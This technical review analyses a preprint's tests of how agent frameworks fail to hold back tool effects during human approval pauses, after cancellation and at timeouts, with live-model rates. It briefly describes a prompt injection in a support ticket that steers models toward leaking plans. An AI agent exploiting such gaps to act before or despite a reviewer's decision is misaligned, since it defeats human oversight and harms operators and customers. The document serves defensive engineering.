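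LangGraph restarts the node whenever it receives an answer, so a "no" would trigger the second refund just as an approval does. A node that sends a refund and then asks three questions in turn runs once at first and once more after each answer, so it sends four refunds. LangChain warns about a related pattern, in which a node keeps asking until it receives a valid answer. Each resume replays all the earlier attempts, so each mistyped answer causes more repetition.

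When a node calls a nested graph as a function and that graph pauses, both the calling node and the node that paused inside the nested graph restart on resume. If the calling node issued a refund before the call, it would issue the refund again, even though the interrupt is in different code, possibly written by someone else.

The other three designs issued the effect once. The OpenAI SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework save completed results in the record from which a run resumes, while LlamaIndex restores the progress of its steps from saved context. Khan also restored the Microsoft checkpoint in a fresh process, and the effect still happened only once. Khan did not test this in CrewAI because CrewAI couldn't save the state of a crew (its term for a group of agents) that had tools.

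The difference between the two groups is smaller than the table suggests, because LangGraph also keeps completed work. In the random sweep, the gate's node ran again on resume in all 1,000 graphs, but every completed effect happened exactly once because it was in a separate node that had already finished. In the replay probe, the refund is in a node that stopped halfway, and LangGraph discards that partial run. Khan describes the clean LlamaIndex result as a completed step that did not run again, which is closer to the sweep than to an interrupted step. The results show that some documented ways of pausing avoid duplicates, but not that an effect before a pause is safe wherever a developer puts it in those three frameworks.

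The sweep also supports one of LangChain's remedies, moving the effect into a separate node. That node should run after the approval node if the effect needs approval, and before it otherwise. Running both nodes in the same superstep would prevent the duplicate effect but cause the leak.

Anthony, a developer, asked on the LangChain forum how a node can detect that it is resuming. As an alternative, a respondent suggested that the node could write a marker into the graph's state and skip the effect if the marker is already there. But a node's ordinary state updates take effect only when it returns, and a paused node has not returned, so the marker would be missing on the second pass. An earlier node could save the marker, but then the developer has split the node anyway. The internal flag that Anthony's team had found is also unreliable. LangGraph also sets it when it retries a node after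 an error, so code that used the flag to skip a refund might skip one that the failed attempt never sent.

LangChain recommends another arrangement when the approval happens in an outside system. One node submits the job to that system and saves its identifier, and a separate node pauses. On resume, the graph looks up the job's status instead of submitting it again. The operator's reply resumes the run but shows only that the operator has come back, because the decision is held in the outside system. In the lamp example, the payment service could hold a pending refund under its own number until a manager approves it there. If the agent's node ran again, it would only check that refund.

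An effect that happens only once may no longer be the right one. LangChain's guide advises developers to reread prices, stock and policies after a long pause before acting on the answer. For example, a manager may approve the lamp's refund on Monday morning after a colleague already paid it by hand on Saturday. The barrier contract does not cover this case, because the agent's refund would still be approved and happen only once.

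Khan's Temporal test gives the clearest positive result on resumption. Khan shut down the worker, the program that executes the workflow, while the workflow waited for approval. After the decision arrived, a new worker rebuilt the run from its full history. The effect before the wait still occurred only once. Khan had limited each activity to a single attempt, so automatic retries could not have affected the count. This kind of engine solves the replay problem for work it has recorded as complete, but it does not fix the leak between branches.

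Khan ranks the sibling leak as the more severe failure because it can make a rejection useless when the action can't be undone. The harm from a replay depends on whether the outside service recognizes duplicates. The ranking seems right when the operator wanted to review the leaked action. In a run with a single branch, however, only the replay can occur, and it can result from an ordinary approval without any mistake by the approver.

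### Later releases and independent checks

Zhan and colleagues compared later releases of LangGraph, the OpenAI SDK and CrewAI than those Khan tested, but they did not rerun Khan's probes. Khan checked stability across releases only for LangGraph, and notes that upstream fixes may change individual results.

The replay result probably holds for the five patch releases after the one Khan tested. LangChain's guide to interrupts includes a feature from the last of these, 1.2.12, and still describes the restart. A change in this behavior would break the guide's stated rules. It is unclear whether the leak persists in current releases, although the guide contains no sign that LangChain has changed how a superstep ends.

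Anthony's team also saw the restart that Khan found. They used LangGraph 1.1.2, an earlier release, and got duplicate log lines every time a run resumed. The duplicated effect was trivial, but the cause was the same as in Khan's replay probe. Developers have separately reproduced a duplicate-effect bug that Khan reported to LangGraph's maintainers. That bug occurs when a process crashes while saving its state, so reproducing it supports the general concern about repeated effects but doesn't replicate the approval test.

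No one else is known to have repeated the sibling-leak probes. Khan got identical verdicts in at least three environments, which makes a fault in one machine's setup unlikely. But Khan both designed and ran the tests, and a probe that misrepresents a framework's intended use will do so on every machine. Khan's code package includes a command that recalculates the main figures from stored logs, which can catch arithmetic errors but doesn't rerun the frameworks.

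The tests would be easy to repeat because the probes need no model or paid account and Khan names the exact releases. The most useful repeat would also run current releases, include LangChain's middleware, and have someone familiar with each framework write the workflow as its documentation recommends. If such a workflow still allowed an external effect while waiting for a person's answer, the objection that the developer had designed the graph incorrectly would no longer apply.

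## Framework tests of cancellation and timeout

Approval gates are meant to act before a tool starts, but a cancellation or a deadline often arrives while the tool is running. The barrier contract's fourth clause requires that no further effect of the run occur after the caller has observed the stop. Khan tested this clause on the same six releases with the same kind of probe. An effect that occurs after the caller has observed a cancellation is an orphaned effect. If a deadline ended the run, Khan calls the late effect a "timeout zombie".

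### Why cancelling a caller does not cancel the work

In a function call, the caller waits while the work that produces the result runs. Cancelling usually ends the wait at once, but whether it ends the work depends on where the work runs. Suppose the shop's refund tool spends five seconds on a fraud check before it sends the refund request, and the operator cancels after two seconds. In the last row of the table, the tool skips the check and sends its request after one second. The times are illustrative.

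| Where the work runs | 0–2 s | 2 s: the operator cancels | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python coroutine | Waits for the fraud check | Python raises an exception at the wait and the tool ends | Nothing happens |
| Python function on a worker thread | Runs the fraud check | The caller sees a cancellation; the thread continues | The thread sends the refund |
| JavaScript promise chain that ignores the abort signal | Waits for the fraud check | The caller sees an abort; the chain continues | The chain sends the refund |
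| Payment service | Accepts the request at 1 s | The tool ends; the service continues | The service moves the money |

A coroutine is a Python function that can hand control back to a scheduler, the event loop, at points the programmer marks with "await". Python's asyncio library cancels a coroutine by raising an exception at the await where it is waiting. Unless the coroutine catches the exception and carries on, it ends before reaching the line that sends the refund. The library cannot interrupt a coroutine that computes for a long time without an await.

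A blocking function has no such points. Frameworks run it on a worker thread so that it doesn't block the event loop, which waits on a placeholder for the thread's result. asyncio can cancel the placeholder, but it can't interrupt the thread.

In JavaScript, a promise represents a result that will arrive later, and a program can chain promises so that each step starts when the previous one finishes. Outside code cannot interrupt the chain. The caller can set a flag called an abort signal, but the chain stops early only if its own code checks the flag or passes it to a function that does.

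Once the payment service has accepted a request, ending the tool at most closes a connection, whatever language the tool is written in. Protocols such as MCP and A2A let a caller ask for cancellation but don't guarantee it. If the operator cancels the coroutine while it is waiting for the payment service to reply, asyncio stops it cleanly, but the payment still goes through and the shop loses the reply that would have confirmed it.

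### Results by framework

| Framework and release | Thread-backed tool, run cancelled | Asynchronous tool, run cancelled | Deadline expires during a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Effect landed | No effect | Effect landed (host-level deadline) |
| LlamaIndex core 0.14.23 | Effect landed | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Effect landed | No effect | Effect landed (host-level deadline) |
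| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Effect landed | No effect | No effect from an asynchronous tool; the SDK refuses a timeout on a synchronous one |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Effect landed | No result | Caller blocked until the effect had landed |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Does not apply | Effect landed | Effect landed |

Thread-backed tools left orphaned effects in all five Python frameworks, but asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in the three where Khan tested them. LlamaIndex's own command for cancelling a run raises an exception inside the workflow, but the exception doesn't reach a worker thread. Nobody is known to have repeated these tests.

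In the OpenAI SDK, a single word of code can determine whether cancellation stops a tool. The SDK runs synchronous tools on a worker thread by default, so a refund tool defined with "def" instead of "async def" keeps running after cancellation. The operator's screen looks the same either way. Khan rightly objects that whether cancellation works depends on details the operator can't see.

Khan's Node result applies to JavaScript tools whose developers haven't added support for cancellation. Khan ran the same asynchronous logic in Python and JavaScript, with no special code to support cancellation. Python stops such code by default, whereas JavaScript stops it only if the developer has written a check. A LangGraph.js tool that passes the abort signal to its network call could therefore stop before it sends anything, but JavaScript doesn't warn developers who leave this out.

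Python can't safely kill a thread, so no framework built on asyncio could have stopped the refund once it was running in one. But a framework controls what it reports to the caller. It could report that the run is cancelled but one tool is still working, or it could wait for that tool to finish before confirming the cancellation. It could also run risky tools in a separate process, which the operating system can kill, although killing the process after it has sent the request wouldn't stop the refund.

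Khan ranks orphaned effects below sibling leaks, partly because only one effect in progress is involved. That is true of a tool that performs a single effect, such as the lamp's refund, but a tool that e-mails every customer about a recall could keep sending for an hour.

*Nexus* (2026), which presents a system for running agents across cloud servers and devices, includes a test of this longer kind of tool. The tool had twelve stages, and at each one it waited 200 milliseconds and then wrote a record. The test harness requested cancellation after the third record. In half of the 24 runs, the tool checked for cancellation before each write. All of these runs stopped after three records and had no effects after the system responded to the cancellation. The 24 runs produced 180 records in total, so every run without the check must have completed all twelve stages.

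The check has to be in the tool's own code, and *Nexus* doesn't claim to interrupt arbitrary code or a request to a model. The timing was also favorable, because the harness cancelled just after a write, when the tool was probably in its next wait. A cancellation that arrives between the check and the write doesn't stop that write. The test also didn't measure the overhead of the checks in a run that nobody cancels.

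### Four outcomes at a deadline

One might expect timeouts to follow the same pattern as cancellation. Instead, Khan found four behaviors.

In LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework, the caller received a timeout and the external effect happened afterwards. Khan found no built-in timeout for a whole run in LangGraph or Microsoft Agent Framework and used a host-level deadline, in which the program that started the run sets its own timer and stops waiting when it expires. These two tests don't cover the timeout for individual nodes that LangGraph introduced in release 1.2.0. Khan doesn't mark the LangGraph.js result as a host-level deadline.

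Only LlamaIndex and asynchronous tools in the OpenAI SDK produced no external effects after the timeout. The LlamaIndex result is hard to reconcile with the cancellation test, in which a worker thread kept going after the run ended. The preprint doesn't specify what kind of tool the LlamaIndex timeout test used. If it was asynchronous, a blocking refund tool might still issue a refund after the deadline.

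The OpenAI SDK raises an error as soon as a developer tries to attach a timeout to a synchronous tool. LangGraph also rejects such timeouts, and Khan considers this a sound design. The developer learns of the problem while building the agent, before any customer is involved. However, the tool has no deadline until someone rewrites it. As in LangGraph, moving the blocking code to a thread inside an asynchronous function would probably avoid the error without making it possible to stop the work.

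CrewAI's built-in time limit doesn't release the caller when it expires. If the limit is 30 seconds and the refund tool takes 90, the caller waits 90 seconds, the refund goes out, and then the timeout error appears. Khan lists this as a separate kind of failure because CrewAI satisfies the fourth clause, since nothing takes effect after the caller observes the stop. Yet the caller receives an error for a refund that succeeded. An employee who reads "timed out" as "not paid" may send the money again, so the shop's risk of paying twice is much the same as with a late effect.

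### What the caller knows afterwards

That risk comes from treating a timeout as a failure, when it only means no answer came in time. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) separates what happened in the world from what the calling program observed. After a timeout, a payment has either happened or not, but the program has to record its outcome as unknown. If the program retries, it may pay an invoice twice. If it assumes success, it may close an order that nobody paid for. If it tries to undo the payment, it may refund money it never sent.

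Database systems have long resolved such uncertainty with a recovery protocol that the participants run until they agree on the outcome. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a third-party tool runs no such protocol, so the outcome stays unknown unless the tool offers a way to settle it, such as a page for checking status or safe handling of a repeated request under the same idempotency key. The standard annotations in MCP can't fully express such guarantees. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on servers in the official MCP registry and found that the annotations are common but give only coarse hints.

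Checking whether an action went through before retrying it doesn't always prevent a duplicate. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate effects in agents, gives its agents a tool for publishing posts on several social networks. According to the tool's description, a new Weibo post can take up to three minutes to appear in the list of posts, and only Mastodon honors an idempotency key. An agent whose Weibo post times out could check the list a minute later, not find the post and publish it again.

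In many agents, the model decides whether to retry. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested such decisions on four synthetic software-engineering tasks. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna had access to a valid idempotency key and an extra key. It reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the extra key as a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt described it as an "Alternative key string". Three further wordings of each kind gave a similar gap, 27 of 120 against 113 of 120.

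GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the valid key every time in the original comparison, so not all current models have this weakness. But a shop has little reason to let its model choose the key. The software around the model can build the key from the order number and attach it to every attempt, so that the wording of a prompt can't cause a second payment.

### The same tests on Temporal

Khan also ran the cancellation and timeout tests on Temporal, the durable-execution engine. In the approval tests, Temporal had not repeated completed work after a restart, but an activity running in parallel with a wait for approval had still committed its effect. Khan used release 1.30.0 of Temporal's Python library with a local development server and got the same results in two environments, which covered server releases 1.31.1 and 1.31.2.

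An activity is Temporal's term for a function that does outside work, such as issuing the refund. A long activity can send heartbeats, which are regular signals to the server that it is still running. According to Khan, heartbeats are also the only channel that Temporal documents for delivering a cancellation to an activity. Khan cancelled two versions of the same blocking activity:

- Without heartbeats, the activity committed its effect after the caller had already observed the cancellation.
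- With heartbeats, the activity received the cancellation and committed nothing.

Both activities did the same job, so the comparison shows that the engine can stop blocking code if the code regularly gives it a chance to. That doesn't help much with a refund that is one long call to an outdated payment library, because the developer can send a heartbeat before or after the call but not during it.

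Temporal also let an activity that ran past its deadline commit its effect after the caller had observed the timeout. Its log recorded the completion of an activity that had already timed out. Allowing retries, which Khan's tests did not allow, could make this worse, because Temporal might start a second refund while the first is still running.

Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as cooperative and explains how timeouts behave, so Khan does not claim that Temporal broke a promise here either. The tests are useful to teams deciding whether to adopt it. Moving an agent to Temporal should prevent the duplicates caused by rerunning completed steps, but the team would still have to add heartbeats to its tools and handle late effects.

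### Designs that make the choice explicit

Some newer designs have the operator choose when a cancellation stops the agent. *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes three modes in Eino, CloudWeGo's agent framework for the Go programming language, which were introduced in an early test release, 0.9.0-alpha.9. An agent can stop immediately, after the current model call, or after all current tool calls. CloudWeGo calls the last two safe points, and a developer can combine them so that the agent stops at whichever comes first.

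If the operator cancels while the model is still writing its request for the lamp refund, stopping after the model call should prevent the refund, because the tool hasn't started. Stopping only after tool calls would presumably let the refund go ahead, since the run couldn't stop before the refund tool finished. If the tool is already running, it is better to wait for it to finish, so that the shop learns whether it paid.

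A safe point may never arrive if a tool hangs. CloudWeGo therefore tells developers to always set a time limit, after which Eino escalates to an immediate cancellation. The guide doesn't explain what an immediate cancellation does to a tool that is already running. In its sample agent, the code watches for the cancellation signal while it waits, which suggests that here too a tool has to handle the signal itself. Eino reports more than most frameworks. The caller can tell whether the agent stopped at a safe point, whether Eino escalated, or whether the agent had finished before the cancellation took effect. After an escalation, the operator would know to check with the payment service.

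Eino's default scope is less cautious, because cancelling an agent affects only that agent unless the developer sets an option to include other agents that it uses as tools. CloudWeGo advises leaving this option off when in doubt. Leaving it off may suit an agent answering a chat message, but if a subordinate agent issues refunds, cancelling the main agent could leave the subordinate one running. Eino's separate command for stopping a continuously running service includes nested agents, whether the stop is immediate or graceful.

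*Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for embedding agents in other software, deals more with how cancellations are recorded. The runtime passes a cancellation token to each tool that supports one and logs a final entry for every tool call, so no call appears unfinished. It also tells the model not to attempt a denied action by other means, which makes a workaround less likely. But a tool that doesn't support the token may still have had its effect, even if its log entry reads "cancelled".

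Structured concurrency goes further by changing the programming language or library. The developer starts parallel tasks inside a marked block of code, and the program can't leave the block until all of them have ended. Cancelling the block cancels every task in it. Khan names Python's Trio library, Java's Project Loom, Kotlin and Swift as examples, and contrasts them with the tested frameworks, which use asyncio and JavaScript promises without these rules.

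Structured concurrency can't interrupt a blocking thread either. If the refund tool runs on such a thread, a strict block has to wait for it, so the caller is in the same position as with CrewAI's time limit, but at least the program can't go on as if the work had stopped. Adopting structured concurrency would also require rewriting the core of an existing framework, and it wouldn't affect approval gates or replay, as Khan notes.

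### Orphans in remote procedure calls

Khan traces the orphaned effect to remote procedure calls and cites Birrell and Nelson's 1984 paper on implementing them. A remote procedure call lets a program use a function on another machine as if it were local. If the calling machine crashes or stops waiting, the other machine may continue the work, which computer scientists then call an orphaned computation.

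Work in a worker thread can outlive its caller, just as work on a remote machine can, even though the thread runs on the same computer as the event loop. Both look like ordinary function calls in the code, so a developer has no reason to suspect this. When an agent calls a payment service through a worker thread, the problem occurs twice, once between the event loop and the thread and again between the thread and the service. Structured concurrency can deal with the first but cannot control the payment service.

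*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) isolates a problem that remains even when a worker follows the protocol exactly. In its test, the worker scheduled an effect, received and acknowledged a cancellation, and then presented the effect. With cancellation alone, the receiving end could still accept it. The receiving end rejected the same effect only after the test's controller had also set up a fence there, which is a rule against work under the revoked authority.

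## Experiments with live models: how often the failure is triggered

In Khan's framework tests, a script proposed the tool calls. The tests show that an effect on a parallel branch can occur while a run waits for approval, but not how often this happens with a real model. That depends on how often the model proposes a plan that triggers the leak and how often the framework then lets the effect occur. Khan measured both with live models. There is no known measurement of the rate in production, which also depends on what companies ask their agents to do and how they set up approval.

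### What the models proposed

Khan wrote ten tasks. Each gave the model two tools that only read data and one consequential tool, which would need approval in a real deployment. Five tasks asked for a single outcome, and five had the form "look up X and then do Y". To avoid steering the models, Khan wrote prompts that didn't name the tools or mention doing things at the same time. Each model attempted each task 100 times, at a setting that let its answers vary. The tools returned canned results. A run ended at the first turn that contained the consequential call, which Khan never executed.

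Khan counted a run if the model put the consequential call in the same turn as at least one harmless call (a "mixed turn"). In the lamp example, the model would request the refund and an order lookup together, without waiting for the lookup's result.

| Model and serving path | Runs that called the consequential tool | Share with a mixed turn | Most affected task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, through OpenRouter | 1,000 | 14% | Cleanup, 75 of 100 |
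| Claude Sonnet 4.6, through OpenRouter | 980 | 4% | Transfer, 34 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google | 1,000 | 2% | Invoice, 17 of 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, through Together AI | 769 | 8% | Cleanup, 57 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4-flash, from DeepSeek | 975 | 0% | None |

The pooled percentages depend heavily on which tasks Khan wrote. GPT-4o often produced mixed turns on the cleanup task and never on the transfer task, while Claude did the reverse. Without each model's most affected task, GPT-4o's rate would halve to about 7%, Claude's and Llama's would fall to about 1% or less, and Gemini's would fall to zero. Khan gives a 95% interval of 12% to 17% for GPT-4o, but this covers only the randomness between runs. A different set of ten tasks could easily produce a rate outside it.

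Khan found similar rates for GPT-4o and Claude when repeating the same tasks. In a smaller pilot that used each vendor's own interface, with 25 runs per task, the pooled rates were 15% for GPT-4o and 3% for Claude.

### A misleading zero

Khan originally sent the requests for all five models through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many providers through one interface. There, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B produced mixed turns in at most 0.3% of the runs that called the consequential tool. These low rates alone could suggest that the models are careful with risky actions.

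To check whether caution explained the near-zero rates, Khan removed the consequential tool from one task, leaving only the two lookups and no reason to be careful. GPT-4o still requested both lookups in one turn in 12 of 15 trials. The other three models never did so in 30 trials each. Llama made exactly one call in all 30 trials, DeepSeek made exactly one in 29, and Gemini called neither tool in 28. The near-zero rates therefore couldn't be evidence of caution. Either something in the relay suppressed parallel calls or the models had learned to make one call at a time, but Khan could not fully separate the two explanations.

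Khan then tested each model family on a second path, which produced the last three rows of the table. Llama gives the cleanest comparison, because the same model went from almost no mixed turns to 8%. A company that changes its provider could therefore change how often its agent makes parallel calls without changing the model. For Gemini and DeepSeek, Khan changed the version along with the path, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. DeepSeek's zero may mean that the model avoids combining a risky call with lookups, or that it never makes two calls at once in the mode Khan tested. Repeating the lookup-only control on DeepSeek's own interface would show which explanation is right.

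Khan excluded 117 of Llama's 1,000 runs because the model called tools that didn't exist. The exclusions hardly affect the main finding, since only one of those runs came from the cleanup task, where nearly all of Llama's mixed turns occurred.

### From plan to effect

In the next test, Experiment A, live models drove real frameworks. Khan used three tasks that had already produced mixed turns (cleanup, transfer and employee offboarding) and ran each 100 times per model.

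| Model | Framework | Runs in which the effect landed during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LangGraph | 133 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | LangGraph | 26 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LangGraph | 56 of 300 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | LangGraph | 0 of 300 |
| GPT-4o | LlamaIndex Workflows | 121 of 300 |
| GPT-4o | LangGraph.js | 143 of 300 |

The four LangGraph rows add up to Khan's headline figure of 215 leaks in 1,200 runs, or 18%. Khan selected the tasks for their tendency to trigger the failure, so this figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary work. In all six rows, every mixed turn led to a leak and no other run leaked. The differences between the three GPT-4o rows therefore come from variation in the model's answers, not from the frameworks. In effect, Khan measured the same tendency three times and got between 40% and 48%.

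A leak rate of 100% after a mixed turn doesn't show that real agents would leak whenever a model produces such a turn, because the approval is in a different place in the graph that Khan runs than in the plan that Khan counts.

In a mixed turn, only the consequential call needs approval, and the other calls are harmless. If the lamp shop marks its refund tool for approval, the OpenAI Agents SDK should hold the refund, as it did in the framework tests, and run only the lookup.

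Experiment A instead uses a graph with the approval pause on one branch and the consequential effect on the branch beside it. When the model produces a mixed turn, the test sends the refund down this unguarded branch. The refund goes out every time, as did every effect in that position in the random sweep of LangGraph. Khan acknowledges that this 100% rate is close to what the mechanism predicts and treats it as confirmation of the mechanism. Khan considers it less certain how often models produce the plan.

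But that rate isn't the leak rate for most developers either. Marking the refund tool for approval would prevent the leak in a mixed turn. Khan's two-branch graph would leak the refund whenever both branches run, whether or not the model had requested a lookup in the same turn. Khan's percentages would be leak rates only for an agent that converts mixed turns into that graph, and the preprint does not show that anyone has deployed one.

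The live runs show that the leak also occurs with real model output, which the scripted tests had left in doubt. They also extend the finding to a second scheduler and a second programming language. When approval is attached to individual tools, however, a more dangerous plan is one with two consequential calls in a single turn, such as a refund and the e-mail announcing it, where the developer has marked only one for approval.

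### Customer-service episodes

Khan looked for both kinds of plan in tasks that someone else had written. The tasks came from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The agent can read and change a database of orders or reservations, and it must follow a written company policy. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude through episodes of the benchmark. The benchmark's agent is programmed to keep only the first call in each group of tool calls, so Khan recorded every group before the agent discarded the rest.

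The models made parallel calls in about one in seven of the 431 turns that used tools, nearly always to read several things at once. In 71 turns, the model called at least one tool that changes the database, and none of these turns also included a harmless read. GPT-4o made two or more changes in 9 of its 52 such turns, while Claude never did in its 19.

These samples are small. Even if the turns are independent, zero in 71 is compatible with a true rate of about 4%, and Claude's zero in 19 with a rate of about 15%.

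Khan concludes that current models tend to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time, so the failure is "rare by model habit rather than absent by construction". A simpler explanation, which the preprint doesn't mention, is that the models were very probably following an instruction, at least in part. The benchmark's retail policy, reproduced in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), includes an instruction to make at most one tool call at a time. Khan used the benchmark's own agent, and according to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), every tool-calling agent in the benchmark receives the policy word for word as its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

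The same policy requires the agent to describe each change and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. By the time the customer agrees to a refund, the agent has usually already looked up the order, so it has little left to read in the turn that issues the refund. This could keep the count of mixed turns near zero even for a model that often makes parallel calls.

The effect of the one-call rule is uncertain. The models didn't always follow it, since they made parallel calls in one turn in seven. Yao and colleagues found that removing the entire policy from GPT-4o's prompt lowered its success rate on retail tasks only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that the model relied little on the policy there. On airline tasks, however, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Deleting the one-call sentence and repeating Khan's count would be an easy way to settle the question.

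Until then, the episodes are weak evidence about what models do by default. They are somewhat better evidence about one precaution a developer might take, which is to prohibit parallel calls in the prompt. GPT-4o very probably had such a rule in its prompt, yet it still combined several changes in about one of every six turns that changed anything.

### Tasks that need two effects

Khan also tested the opposite kind of task, using five operations with two consequential steps each, such as deploying software and notifying a team, or merging code and announcing it. GPT-4o attempted each operation 100 times and requested both effects in a single turn in all 500 runs.

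Such plans are risky even without an approval gate, because the announcement can go out before anyone knows whether the deployment worked. If only the deployment needed approval and someone rejected it, the team would be left with a false announcement. That is much closer to a harmful leak than a refund paired with a lookup.

However, the 500 runs only estimate how often the failure occurs on the tasks Khan selected, which Khan acknowledges by calling the result a conditional rate. Khan tested only GPT-4o, using five prompts. The identical outcomes show that GPT-4o responds consistently to those prompts, but not how it would respond to a wide range of work.

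To see how common such tasks are, Khan counted the database changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. The solutions to 45 of the 115 retail tasks (39%) and 15 of the 50 airline tasks (30%) required at least two changes. In most of these, two of the changes were consecutive.

A task that needs two changes doesn't necessarily let an agent make them at once. In an airline episode that Yao and colleagues describe, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent proposes cancelling the reservation and booking a new one. A careful agent would wait for the outcome of one step before taking the other. The figures of 39% and 30% are therefore closer to an upper limit on the opportunities for harmful parallel calls in this benchmark than to an estimate of how often such calls would occur. The benchmark's designers wanted realistic tasks but didn't sample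 them from a company's records.

Khan attributes the difference between the two experiments to task structure, arguing that models act step by step on exploratory or single-effect tasks and in parallel when a task has several independent effects. This can't be the whole explanation, because more than a third of the benchmark's tasks need several changes, and GPT-4o usually made them one at a time. The one-call rule and the requirement to ask the customer first could explain much of the difference, since Khan's description of the authored operations includes neither.

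### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B date from 2024, and all the models in the table have newer successors. GPT-4o's age matters most because Khan's most striking results depend on it. It was the only model used in the 500 runs, the only one tested on LlamaIndex and LangGraph.js, and the only one that combined several changes in the customer-service episodes.

Studies of other subjects contain some newer figures on how often models make several tool calls in one turn. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) counted the tool calls of six models that search a mathematical library and submit code to a proof checker. GPT-5.4 issued three searches at once in 77% of the turns in which it searched. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never made more than one call in a turn. No model submitted code twice in the same turn, although nothing explicitly forbade it. Four of the six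 never combined a search with a submission, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.4% of turns and Gemini 3 Flash in 0.14%.

This supports Khan's account of model habits better than the customer-service episodes do, because here the models could have submitted in parallel and didn't. But submitting to a proof checker has no irreversible effect, and a model has an obvious reason to see the verdict before submitting again. The study doesn't show what these models would do with a deployment and an announcement.

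Other figures suggest that parallel calls are becoming routine. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks from real products, Grok-4.5 averaged 2.06 tool calls per turn and Seed-2.1-Pro 1.80, while some other models averaged at least four. Models that made more calls per turn usually finished in fewer rounds and used fewer tokens, the units of text by which vendors charge, so developers have a financial reason to encourage parallel calls. The averages combine calls that only read data with calls that change something, so we can't tell from them how often a turn includes a call that should wait for approval.

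Developers can also set the number of calls themselves. *W&D* (2026), a study of research agents, tried two ways of getting a model to make a chosen number of parallel calls: an instruction in the system prompt and a message before each turn. The prompt in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) limits a customer-service agent to one call per turn. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, keeps the one-call rule in its retail policy. Because these instructions differ so much, a rate measured for a model under one prompt may not hold for the same model in another company's agent.

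### The dispute over how common the failure is

Khan concedes that the failure is probably uncommon in everyday use but argues that operators should close the gap anyway, partly because the failure can be severe. Engineers put interlocks on dangerous machines because an accident would be irreversible, even if accidents are rare, and holding back an effect has little downside when no parallel effect exists. This argument doesn't depend on the measured rates. It is persuasive for large payments or production deployments, but less so for an action that a shop can correct with an apology.

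Khan also argues that ordinary rates don't apply when someone is trying to cause the failure. When Khan placed a malicious instruction in a support ticket, models varied from almost always producing the triggering plan to never producing it. Every such plan led to a leak in the two-branch test graph. An attacker can therefore make some models produce the plan more often, though the doubt about how well the graph represents real approval gates applies here too.

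Khan's weakest claim is that leaks are becoming more common, because the data come from a single period and can't show a trend. If anything, the emission study suggests the opposite, since its two oldest models produced the most mixed turns, although differences between vendors could explain this. *E-Bench* is better evidence that parallel calling is widespread, but a rise in parallel reads wouldn't by itself cause a leak.

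If a developer has put a refund and an approval request on parallel branches of a graph, the model's usual behavior has little effect on whether the failure occurs. Estimating how common such graphs are would require examining the systems companies have deployed, because more trials of models on prompts wouldn't show this.

An estimate of harm would also need the rate at which people reject requests. If the manager goes on to approve a leaked refund, the shop has lost its chance to review it but hasn't paid anything it didn't want to pay. As an invented example, suppose that 4% of an agent's runs let an unreviewed effect through during a pause, and that reviewers would have rejected one in twenty of those effects. Then 2 runs in 1,000 would produce an effect that a reviewer would have rejected. An operator could measure the real rates by comparing the times of approval requests and decisions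 with the times at which the payment service and the mail server recorded the run's effects. The agent's own log might not be enough, because it can omit late effects.

The models in Khan's emission study had no sign that any tool was behind a gate, so the study doesn't show how a model would act if it learned during a run that refunds wait for approval. It might start putting other actions in the same turn to save time, or it might become more cautious and act one step at a time. Khan takes no position on which is more likely.

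## Public reports of stops that did not stop

Khan built the workflows for both the framework tests and the live-model runs. Bug reports from people working on their own projects can show whether the same failures occur without a researcher arranging them. Khan searched the public issue trackers of the six frameworks and counted thirteen incidents in which an outside user ran into one of these failures. Five involved several approval requests open at once, six involved work that ran again on resume, and two involved cancellation.

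### How Khan searched and sorted

Khan began with twenty items. Eleven were "direct" incidents, in which a stop control failed. Three were "adjacent" reports with the same root cause, and six were "context", such as users' questions and practitioners' articles. While revising the preprint, Khan searched each framework's tracker with six keyword queries based on the failures that the probes test. The searches returned 130 distinct candidates, 72 of them from outside the largest tracker. After reading each thread in full, Khan added two direct incidents and 24 adjacent reports. The direct incidents date from March 2025 to May 2026, and Khan checked their status in July 2026.

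Khan sorts reports strictly by where the fault lies. In a LangChain forum thread, *[LangSmith Studio Issue] when resuming from an interrupt inside a subgraph*, a team describes a customer-support agent it was testing in LangChain's development tool. A supervisor passes billing questions to a nested graph, which asks the customer for an invoice number. Resuming after a question in the main graph worked, but after a question in the nested graph the tool seemed to start again. Khan counts a report of this kind as adjacent because the fault is in a development tool, not the framework. Another adjacent report describes an approved call that ran twice when a run resumed. A duplicate refund has the same effect whichever layer is at fault, so the thirteen leave out some reports that matter to operators.

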